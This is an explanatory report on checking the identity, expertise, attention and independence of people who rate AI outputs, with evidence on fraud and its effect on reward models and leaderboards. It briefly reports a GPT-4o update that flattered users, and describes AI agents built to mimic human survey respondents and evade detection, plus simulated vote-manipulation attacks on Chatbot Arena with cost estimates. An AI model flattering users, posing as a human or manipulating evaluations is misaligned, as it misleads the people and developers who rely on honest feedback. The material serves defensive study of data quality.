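# Authenticating human raters of AI outputs: effects on fraud, participation, expertise and independence

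## What does it mean to authenticate a rater?

Much of the information that developers use to train, rank and test AI systems comes from people who judge the systems' outputs. A rater is anyone who gives such a judgement, whether a contractor paid by the hour, a doctor grading medical answers, a visitor voting on a public website or an ordinary user pressing a thumbs-up button. Authenticating a rater means checking a claim about that person, either before accepting the feedback or while it comes in. The claim can be as simple as that the rater is not a bot, or as demanding as that the rater is a licensed physician who read both answers and reached a view alone. A check that is enough to settle the simple claim is usually not enough to settle the demanding one.

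### Four channels of feedback

Much of the training on human feedback starts with preference comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the volume in the millions of samples and names Scale AI, Appen and Outlier among the companies that provide such data. According to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), raters range from crowdworkers, who are quick and cheap but uneven, to doctors, lawyers and linguists, who are scarce and expensive. A developer typically uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that raters would probably prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the AI system more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference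 optimisation instead trains the system on the same pairs without a separate reward model.

Users of a product often give feedback as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company compares candidate models in small trials using aggregate thumbs data. In April 2025 it also added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, and that users' preference for agreeable answers had probably amplified the shift. This did not require anyone to cheat, and checking every user's identity would not have changed the signal.

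ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to the same question and asks them to choose one. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies this feature as a source of preference comparisons from people who know their own questions best.

Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, ranks models by public vote. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose between them. The names appear only afterwards, and under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing do not affect the ranking. Visitors may vote as often as they like. The site lists a model only once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

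Expert grading uses far fewer people. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, had two annotators from a university counselling programme each code the same 60 responses to check whether AI-generated ratings agreed with those of clinically trained raters. A careless grader in that study would have supplied half of the human evidence, whereas a careless voter on Arena supplies a thousandth or less of the evidence about a model.

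### From a click to a score

Suppose a paid rater reads two answers, i and j, to a question about a child's fever. Before the rater clicks, the reward model gives i a score of 1.2 and j a score of 0.4. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that a rater will prefer i:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The predicted probability that a rater will choose i depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give one half. A difference of 0.8 gives 1/(1 + 0.449), or 0.69, so about 69 raters in 100 are expected to choose i.

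Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible, and a click moves the scores further the more it departs from the prediction. A click on i raises s_i and lowers s_j in proportion to 1 − 0.69, or 0.31. A click on j lowers s_i and raises s_j in proportion to 0.69. The surprising click therefore moves the scores more than twice as far as the expected one, whether it comes from a paediatrician who noticed a dangerous dose or from a script. In a reward model, a neural network produces the scores, so the click also shifts the scores of other answers that resemble i and j. On Arena, each model has a single score, which the site estimates from all the votes with the same formula.

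The formula has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that developers routinely assume, often without noticing, that each label is a fair draw from the preferences of a whole population. Their model adds a rater who sometimes flips a coin. If half the clicks on the pair above were coin flips, answer i would win about 59.5 per cent of the time instead of 69, and the fitted gap between the two answers would shrink from 0.8 to about 0.38. Such a rater is hard to spot because a preference comparison usually has no correct answer to check the click against. Even two careful raters can click differently, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and combine many qualities into one number, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes.

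### Six separate claims

Treating a click as a fair draw takes several things for granted, and each is a claim that someone could test:

1. The rater is human, and not a script or an AI agent.
2. The rater counts once. The opposite is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by controlling many accounts.
3. The rater is the named person, in the stated place.
4. The rater has the stated expertise. A credential, such as a degree or licence, is third-party evidence for this.
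5. The rater attended to this item. Proof of engagement can be time spent, recorded activity, or correct replies to gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed into the work.
6. The rater judged independently, without copying another person or an AI system and without an agreement to favour one side.

An identity check by phone number, document or face video helps establish whether the rater is human, unique and correctly named. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a check into three steps, though it was written for government services rather than rating platforms. Resolution singles out one real person among those the service deals with. Validation confirms that the document is genuine and its details are accurate. Verification ties the document to the person presenting it, for instance by comparing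 their face with the photograph. These steps take place before the account opens, so they do not show who is using it a month later, because accounts can be transferred. They also do not show what the person knows or reads.

A cardiologist might show a rating platform a passport, a face video and a medical licence, then paste a question and both answers into a chatbot and click whichever answer it recommends. The rater is a real person with one account, a true name and expertise in cardiology, but the rating reflects the chatbot's opinion. If forty other verified doctors do the same with the same chatbot, the forty-one ratings the platform pays for amount to roughly one independent opinion.

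A rater's identity, effort and independence can also vary separately. A retired teacher who signs up under a false name may read every word of both answers. Someone with five phone numbers may read them just as closely and then vote five times. Five colleagues who are honest about their names and degrees may discuss each item together and then all submit the most confident colleague's view.

Some research teams have built their recruitment around these gaps. The vendor that supplied raters for *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-like AI responses sound in 47 languages, verified identity and location and then made all raters pass a fluency test, wherever they lived. Annotators for *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, were comparable to raters of AI outputs. They had to show a master's degree or higher, but the organisers evidently did not take the degree as proof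 of skill, because annotators also had to score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book test and then label 50 samples with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 against a reference set. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect.)

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes separate checks for attention and independence. Its 599 raters, from the online research panel Prolific, compared pairs of AI assistant responses. Each could make only one submission, of six items, and the form required a minimum amount of detail. The interface hid an AI-written comparison of the two responses until the rater had submitted labels, a preference and a written explanation. This removed one source of influence, though a rater could still open a chatbot in another tab.

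A platform can check a rater's degree or passport at sign-up and rely on the result for some time. But attention and independence can change from one judgement to the next, even within a day, so testing them at sign-up gives only weak evidence about how the rater will judge later items.

### False acceptance, false rejection and what follows from doubt

A check can accept someone whose claim is untrue (a false acceptance) or reject someone whose claim is true (a false rejection). For automated document checks, NIST allows at most 1 in 10 fraudulent documents to pass and at most 1 in 10 genuine documents to fail. The limits for one-to-one face comparison are stricter, at 1 in 10,000 for false matches and 1 in 100 for false non-matches.

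A check that performs exactly at the 0.1 limit wrongly accepts 10% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants, so its effects depend on who applies. If 50 of 1,000 applicants have forged documents, the check stops 45 of them and admits 5. It also rejects 95 of the 950 honest applicants, so about two thirds of the people it rejects are honest. NIST requires services to offer redress for such failures.

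Checks on behaviour can also wrongly reject some raters and wrongly accept others. *UniSRM* (2026), which introduces a reward model for speech, excluded raters who kept failing gold items, answered extremely fast or always chose the left-hand recording, and replaced their labels with new ones. It shuffled left and right for each rater, so an honest rater has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing left ten times in a row. A rule that excluded raters for doing so would rarely reject an honest one. It would also rarely catch a rater who clicks at random, so the other tests would have to catch that rater.

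False rejection is harder to define when raters differ in taste. Candidate raters for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, could move on to live work only if their labels agreed closely enough with those of experts. This threshold is a sensible way to screen out raters who make factual errors, but on questions of fairness or tone it may remove a careful rater who disagrees with the experts.

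A platform that doubts a rater can exclude them or give their feedback less weight. A vote with a weight of 0.2 has a fifth of a full vote's influence on the Bradley–Terry scores. Weighting protects poorly against duplicate accounts, because someone with fifty accounts at that weight still has the equivalent of ten full votes. It suits inattention better, because attention comes in degrees and excluding a half-attentive rater would discard some real judgement.

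Cai and Li estimate those degrees for ordinary users. They draw the two answers from models of unequal strength and track each user's choices over time, on the theory that a user who reads the answers will favour the stronger model more often. In their formula, a user picks the stronger model with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of the population that would prefer its answer and η runs from 0 for random choice to 1 for full attention. They then keep only the labels of users whose estimated η is above a chosen level. They acknowledge that a user's choices alone can't separate attention from the difference in answer quality. A user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time may be fully attentive (η = 1) and comparing answers of nearly equal quality (p = 0.6), or barely attentive (η = 0.2) and comparing answers where everyone would prefer the stronger model's (p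 = 1). Their analysis therefore assumes that the stronger model's win rate is known and equal across users. Where that assumption fails, a person with unusual questions can look careless.

Corrections can also apply to many votes at once. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena found in May 2026 that voters in one mode tended to prefer the model on the left. It kept the votes and added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for this bias. This removes the average bias but doesn't identify individual voters who never read the responses. Survey researchers also use weights to compensate for groups that are underrepresented in a sample, but Eckman and colleagues say that machine learning researchers typically do not.

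### Which checks each channel uses

Paid raters tend to face the most checks. Handshake AI, which manages paid annotation and evaluation projects, may ask for proof of identity, qualifications and location, may ask again later, and allows only the verified account holder to do the work. Paid projects often also use entry tests, gold questions and timing rules like those above.

Expert grading relies more on personal knowledge of the few people involved. The experts for *MENLO* had a 30-minute language interview, and the two counselling annotators in *What Users Cannot See* came from the researchers' own university. To keep their ratings independent, the two worked separately and could not see the AI-generated ratings.

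Public voting platforms require little of raters before they vote and filter the votes afterwards. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that such rankings are open to manipulation without bot protection and other defences. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. In January 2026, it extended its data-quality filters and began removing duplicate votes on images and video. By March, only the person who wrote a prompt could vote on the resulting videos, but none of these measures tests raters' expertise.

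Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings appear to involve the least scrutiny of individual raters. OpenAI describes weighting its reward signals against one another but does not describe testing the people who press the buttons. The usual tests are also poorly suited to these ratings. Cai and Li observe of in-product comparisons that the user chooses the question, so the platform cannot insert one with a known answer or require anyone to judge the same pair twice.

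## How common is dishonest feedback, and how much harm can it do?

Any of the six claims behind a rating can be false, and nobody has measured how often each one is false among people who rate AI outputs. The best measurements come from online survey research, and most of them cover only the claim that a person, not an AI system, produced the answer. However, survey work and AI rating share platforms. In the survey behind *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), researchers who had crowdsourced free-text answers named evaluating model outputs as their most common purpose (58 per cent). They recruited mostly through Prolific and an older marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to filling in parts of it with generative AI.

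### Chatbot help among survey workers

Most estimates of AI use rely on what workers admit or what detection software flags. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead examined workers' ChatGPT histories. They requested Prolific records from workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier study. Usable records came from 408 people in the United States, Britain and Canada and covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. When a worker had messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing a submission, the researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer. One researcher coded 100 of these submissions by hand and agreed with the model fairly well (a kappa of 0.76).

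ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1 per cent of the total, although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once. The share of workers is much higher because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, and a single assisted one was enough to be counted. Only 13.5 per cent of the workers had used it for 2 per cent or more of their submissions.

Twenty-one workers, or 5 per cent, made 64 per cent of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help, about 217 each, against fewer than seven each for everyone else. Without those 21, the overall rate falls to 0.4 per cent, which implies that even they used ChatGPT for only 5 or 6 per cent of their submissions. A platform that expelled them would remove most of the assisted work but also lose many times as much unassisted work.

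Researchers approved and paid for 99.6 per cent of chatbot-assisted submissions and 99.7 per cent of the others. In 60 cases the chat contained study instructions that prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60. A worker's approval rating, which many projects use as an entry requirement, therefore provides almost no information about chatbot use.

About 55 per cent of the affected submissions included help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, and about 53 per cent included help with a choice, a rating or another answer of fixed form. Both figures are relevant to AI rating, because a preference comparison is subjective and fixed in form. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would not examine a preference given only by clicking.

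The 1 per cent figure is not a rate of dishonesty, because Sehgal and colleagues counted help whether or not the study allowed it, and they usually didn't know the study's rules. They also couldn't see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT had suggested. They observed one platform, which they describe as among the best for data quality, and one chatbot, though 76.5 per cent of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. Leaving out those services probably biases the estimate downwards, although studying only weekly ChatGPT users probably biases it upwards. The records also mix AI rating with every other kind of study. Help was more likely on longer and better-paid tasks, so it may be more common in a project that pays experts to spend half an hour on each item than in the average survey.

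Other researchers have reported much higher figures, often because they counted people or looked at tasks that invite AI use. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that about a third of some 800 Prolific workers had at some point used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, tracked copying and pasting on a page with one open-ended question and found that 45 per cent of their Prolific participants copied or pasted. Copying a question doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, but some answers left little doubt, such as one that mentioned not experiencing confusion as humans do. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, ranks text-heavy tasks as the most exposed and supervised or identity-vetted settings as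 less so. By that ranking, a rater who must justify a rating in a paragraph has more reason to use a chatbot than one who only clicks.

### Fully automated respondents

A chatbot can help a person with one answer, but an AI agent can complete the whole task. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent from OpenAI's o4-mini model. It had an invented persona, a memory of its earlier answers and human-like reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention-check trials. On a question where humans were told to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. It also matched its answers to its persona's education, naming 95.5 per cent of US state capitals correctly when it posed as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30 per cent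 when it posed as someone who had not finished high school.

Westwood concluded that a coherent answer is no longer good evidence that a human wrote it, but acknowledged that nobody had measured precisely how often such fraud occurs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the experiment tested something much easier than real fraud. Westwood gave the agent a survey to complete, whereas a fraudster's agent would have to open a panel account, build up a credible history and take part repeatedly while the platform compared its devices and behaviour with everyone else's. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others could not check the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

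Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tried to measure how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. They recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and ran an automated check for signs of an agent. The check flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on MTurk and 1 per cent or fewer on every other platform. The researchers think they mostly caught old-fashioned scripts rather than AI agents, because the flagged answers were poor, while AI agents that the team ran through the same survey outscored humans on nearly every measure of quality.

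Prolific funded the work, built the detector and employs two of the authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In validation, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The 125 came from only five agents, one of them Prolific's own, so the test provides little evidence about agents designed to evade detection. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, points out that outsiders cannot test the detector because Prolific has not released it. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, and its chief executive cites the low rates in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), which promises customers twice their money back for any response from an AI agent.

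In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI-detection tests to 211 people in person and to a set of AI agents, then kept the five tests that few humans but many agents failed. The most effective tests checked for unnatural typing, such as an overly even rhythm or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent in an MTurk sample. Qualtrics had the second-highest share, at 19.6 per cent. The online samples were small, from 76 to 205 people. Twelve of the 200 Prolific respondents failed, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5 to 10 per cent, and the difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant.

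A test-failure rate is not a rate of AI agents. If a is the share of respondents who are agents, d the share of agents that fail a test and f the share of humans who fail one, then:

failure rate = a·d + (1 − a)·f

If the tests caught every agent (d = 1) and wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of people (f = 0.024), Prolific's 6 per cent would mean that 3.7 per cent of respondents were agents. If the tests caught only half of the agents, that share would be 7.6 per cent. It could be zero if unsupervised people failed more often than people sitting in front of a researcher, perhaps because they pasted text from elsewhere. Agents given ordinary instructions seem unlikely to escape, since the tests caught all of those. One agent evaded detection completely, but its designer knew every test in advance, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

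Westwood measured capability, Gordon and colleagues tried to measure prevalence, and Zhang and colleagues measured test failure, which has several possible causes. Their results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both field studies found low rates on Prolific and very high rates on MTurk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found the same pattern, flagging 8 per cent of Prolific participants and 83.7 per cent of MTurk participants for likely use of language models. The platform a project recruits from probably matters more than any single prevalence figure for online work in general.

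Even on MTurk, a respondent who looks automated may be a person. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, and colleagues showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk workers with a record of poor data. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, 96 per cent of them used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine, and video interviews confirmed that such respondents were people. They had lied about their location, and a test for bots would correctly have classed them as human. Gordon and colleagues likewise found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than any effect of agents or chatbot help.

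### Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed account of fraud in paid AI labelling concerns "Bulba Experts", a programme through which the data company Scale AI supplied training data to Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine report on internal documents from between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale AI was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with spam, including gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning. A former manager told the magazine that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors held them. Some contributors the company caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. The manager said Scale AI once moved 800 spammers into a single team.

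These documents are evidence of large-scale cheating on a project meant for experts, but they don't give the share of workers who cheated. Eight hundred spammers would be 40 per cent of a workforce of 2,000 but 2 per cent of a workforce of 40,000. The documents also don't show how much spam reached Google. Scale AI disputes much of the story and says it removed spam before delivering anything to customers. The programme included written work as well as ratings, so the same problems may not arise in simple preference comparisons.

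The number of people labelled "spammers" is also a weak measure of cheating. Supervisors were advised to look for AI-written text with ZeroGPT, a type of detector that Sehgal and colleagues describe as error-prone. Some memos also called for removing contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Counting the people removed under such a rule would overstate the number of cheats.

### Random votes and directed votes

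How much harm a false rating does depends on which way it points. Suppose honest raters choose the better of two outputs with probability p, and a share e of all votes always backs the worse one. The better output then receives (1 − e)p of the votes, and it loses its majority when:

e > 1 − 0.5/p

If 55 per cent of honest raters prefer the better of two outputs, the worse one can draw level when 9.1 per cent of all votes are dishonest votes in its favour. In 1,000 votes, 909 honest raters would give the better output 500 votes and the worse one 409, and 91 dishonest votes would bring the worse one up to 500. If only 52 per cent of honest raters prefer the better output, 3.8 per cent is enough.

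A rater who clicks at random helps both outputs equally. If a share r of votes is random, the better output's average share of all votes is 0.5 + (1 − r)(p − 0.5), which stays above one half as long as anyone votes honestly. The table compares the two kinds of vote, and its last row uses the 69 per cent support from the earlier example of two answers about a child's fever.

| Honest support for the better output | Share of directed votes that produces a tie | Support if the same share were random instead |
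|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3.8% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| 69% | 27.5% | 63.8% |

Random and directed votes also affect Bradley–Terry scores differently, even when there are far too few of them to flip a majority. When 55 per cent of honest votes favour one of two outputs, their scores differ by 0.20. That gap shrinks to 0.19 if 5 per cent of all votes are random, and to 0.09 if 5 per cent are directed at the worse output.

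Random clicking still costs money, because it shrinks the margin between outputs, and a smaller margin takes more votes to detect. If r is the share of clicks that are random, the number of votes needed grows with 1/(1 − r)². A project therefore needs about 1.6 times as many votes when a fifth of the clicks are random, and four times as many when half are. With few votes, chance alone can also put the worse output ahead.

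If 1 per cent of votes were false and all backed the same side, they could reverse only contests in which the rightful winner had less than 50.5 per cent of the honest votes. But the 1 per cent is an average over 127,000 studies, and the share in a single project could be higher. If five of a project's 100 equally active raters always backed the same side, they could reverse any contest in which the rightful winner had less than 52.6 per cent of the honest votes.

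Most of the cheating described so far was probably not directed at a particular result. A worker who pastes questions into a chatbot to finish sooner has no stake in which answer wins, but a developer whose model is ranked on a public leaderboard does. Nobody has published a measured rate of directed voting on Arena. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) acknowledged in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that even the share of careless voters there is unknown. In October 2024 they showed that fraud was possible by getting automated votes past the site's bot checks, casting only ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

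Careless ratings can bias a result even when nobody intends it. Voters who never read the answers may favour the left-hand one, and raters who consult the same chatbot will share its preferences. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, MTurk respondents rated the ethics of using AI to complete surveys at 2.33 on average, against 0.86 among the people tested in person. Excluding respondents who had failed the AI tests lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, so the suspect answers had pushed it upwards. In one simulation cited by Sehgal and colleagues, AI help on 10 per cent of responses shrank an experimental effect by a tenth, much as random noise would. In another, help on only 4.4 per cent inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

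Inconsistent answers from honest raters can also lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on AI safety judgements, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If those annotators had answered at random, so many reversals would be unlikely unless the votes were close or there were few annotators. The new verdicts were not necessarily more accurate, because the removed annotators may have held a real minority view that they expressed inconsistently.

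### Effects on trained models and rankings

Reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on data with random label noise and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The average score was 0.80 with 25 per cent noise and still 0.72 with 75 per cent. It fell close to chance, at 0.53, only when every label was random. Scores held up better on safety questions than on difficult chat questions, perhaps because raters' preferences about safety are clearer.

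That tolerance also makes damage hard to notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of two sizes after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels is equivalent to having 20 per cent of raters click at random, since a random clicker picks the wrong answer half the time. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which few quality audits would catch. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33 per cent for the larger. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. A model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

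Which pairs had errors also mattered. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the narrowest margins, 40 per cent of the smaller model's preferences flipped, compared with 23 per cent when Wu swapped the clearest pairs instead. This fits the flip threshold, which is lowest for close contests. Carelessness is also hardest to catch on close pairs, because a wrong answer looks like an ordinary difference of taste.

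Errors in a consistent direction can defeat methods designed to cope with noise. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping them according to the length of the answers, which taught the model that shorter answers were better. When 20 per cent or more of the labels were flipped by length, one noise-resistant version of direct preference optimisation performed worse than the ordinary version. Research has also shown that ordinary users' ratings can introduce lasting errors into a model.

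A label can be swapped without the rater being dishonest. Wu also asked 50 Prolific participants to compare pairs of AI responses and justify their choices. On some trials, Wu secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice in 91 per cent of 200 such trials, and many praised the response they had rejected. Raters asked to defend their choices in an audit could therefore fluently defend labels they never gave.

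On leaderboards, the harm depends heavily on how many votes each model has. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, and replaced 10 per cent of them with random ones. Of three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. All three were weak models that together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so chance could easily reorder them. When the replacement votes always favoured the model in question, all three rose, with Llama-2-7b-chat climbing from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th. The experiment treats the original votes as true preferences, although some were presumably careless too.

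The top of a ranking can be even more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched historical Chatbot Arena data for the votes that most influenced the order of the models. Removing 0.003 per cent of the votes, or about two in a dataset of some 50,000, changed which model came first. This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes using the full results, and deleting two at random would almost never matter. But the leader's advantage was so small that a few fraudulent or mistaken votes on particular comparisons could have changed the winner. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were noticeably more robust. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the prompts are the likely reason, but they also found that robustness depends on how far apart the models' scores are, and a wide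 gap would protect a ranking whoever cast the votes.

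## What does an identity check prevent, and what does it miss?

A few hundred votes can reorder a leaderboard, so it matters whether a few hundred people cast them or one person did. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large system cannot reliably tell the difference unless a trusted authority vouches for participants' identities. He was writing about computer networks that keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or cheats. The copies give no protection if one party secretly runs all the machines. A platform that collects ten ratings of the same answer relies on the same redundancy.

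### Why a platform needs someone to vouch for its raters

A platform can learn about a new account from an authority, from its own tests or from other accounts. Without an authority, the holders of two accounts can prove that they are different people only by doing something that one person could not do alone. For example, a platform could set each of 500 new accounts a puzzle that takes a person one minute. One person could get all 500 accounts through in a little over eight hours if each puzzle could be solved at sign-up, but only one account if all the puzzles had to be solved in the same minute.

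Douceur proved that one party can create as many accounts as it likes unless the platform tests every account at the same moment. A public website cannot do this because it cannot make all its visitors show up at once. Even simultaneous tests would let someone with 20 times the minimum resources pass as 20 people.

Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for them, anyone who gets three accounts in can use those accounts to vouch for an unlimited number of others.

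Designers can also make a system depend on an authority without giving it much thought. One storage network of the time identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and Douceur warned that a proposed change to the addressing system would weaken that protection. Similarly, a rating site that allows one account per email address depends on how freely email companies give out addresses. Later research found no easy way around the problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by approach, and about half either recommended certification by a trusted party or described the problem without offering a solution.

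Douceur's result covers what an attacker can do but not what the attack costs. Most defences on real platforms are meant to make extra accounts too expensive to be worth having.

### What each kind of check adds

The common identity checks differ mainly in whose word the platform takes and in what a dishonest rater needs for a second account.

| Check | Who vouches | What a second account takes | What stays unknown |
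|---|---|---|---|
| Email or social login | An email or social media company | Another account, often free | Whether a different person is behind it |
| Phone number | A phone company | Another number | Who holds the phone |
| Identity document | A government | Someone else's document, or a forgery | Whether the document's owner is present |
| Face video matched to the document | A government, plus the platform's own comparison | Another person willing to appear on camera | Who does the work afterwards |

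The largest jump is between the second and third rows. One person can get several phone numbers but normally has only one legal identity. A platform that records names and dates of birth can therefore refuse a second application from the same person, even if they use a driving licence instead of a passport. If the platform also compares each new applicant's face video with those it already has, it can catch one person applying under several names.

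Document checks also make bans harder to evade. The spammers whom Scale AI removed from its programme for Google could return under new accounts, and a platform that asks only for an email address will have trouble stopping them. If each new account requires a different person's passport, a cheat who wants to return has to find a collaborator, so fraud shifts from inventing people towards recruiting them.

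### The price of moving a model up a ranking

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, which security researchers wrote together with Chatbot Arena's developers, puts these obstacles into a formula for the cost of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × account price + N × action price + fixed cost

N is the number of actions (prompts or votes) the attacker needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole account. The fixed cost is for preparing to recognise the target model's answers while its name is hidden, which the researchers estimated at no more than $440. Without defences, one account can do everything and each action costs almost nothing, so the total cost is roughly $440. Chatbot Arena, however, always had some defences, and its developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

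To find N, the researchers simulated attacks on a record of 1.67 million real votes from about 477,000 users. In one simulation, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. The attacker needed 206,000 interactions to cast them, about 66 per vote, because the site chose the competing models more or less at random and the attacker voted only when the target seemed to appear.

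Suppose the site allows 50 interactions per account. The attacker then needs 206,000/50, or 4,120, accounts. At illustrative prices of $1 and $10 per account, these would cost $4,120 and $41,200, both far more than the $440.

The same cap is much weaker if it applies only to votes. At 50 votes per account, 63 accounts could cast all 3,127 votes, at a cost of $630 at the higher price. A site that wants to slow this attack therefore has to count prompts, including those from people who look at two answers and leave without voting.

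A cap also protects less if it resets. With a limit of 50 interactions a day, 42 accounts could make all 206,000 in 100 days, and would cost $420 at $10 each. The one-minute puzzle has the same weakness, since an attacker who can reuse the same resources later doesn't need many of them at once. Waiting has drawbacks for the attacker, because honest votes keep arriving and developers replace their models, but a daily limit still mostly deters people in a hurry.

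Models with few votes are easier to move in the rankings. In the simulation, the model in 129th place had 2,443 votes, against 47,703 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 381 dishonest votes lifted it four places. That took 24,000 interactions, or 480 accounts under the 50-interaction cap. Newly listed models may be similarly exposed, since they start with few votes and Arena may show them more often than others. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, about 49 times as many votes as in the simulation. An established model would probably be harder to move now, but those votes cover many more models and several separate rankings, so multiplying the simulation's interaction and account figures by 49 would not give a reliable estimate.

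### What the defences cost honest users

An attacker who reaches a cap can buy another account, whereas an honest user has to stop. The researchers suggest setting the cap according to the behaviour of ordinary users, for example at their median number of queries. A cap at the median would interrupt up to half of them. A tighter cap makes fraud more expensive. At 10 interactions per account, the attack on first place would take 20,600 accounts instead of 4,120. But a tighter cap would most restrict the enthusiasts who supply many votes each.

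Requiring a small task for each action has a similar problem. A site could require a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop bots, before every vote or prompt, but commercial services solve CAPTCHAs for a fee. At a fifth of a cent each, solving 206,000 of them would add $412 to the attacker's bill. If each puzzle took an honest voter ten seconds, the 1.67 million votes in the simulation's data would have taken about 4,600 extra hours. The fee and the ten seconds are both assumptions, but the attacker's bill would have to be many times larger to justify the time honest voters would lose.

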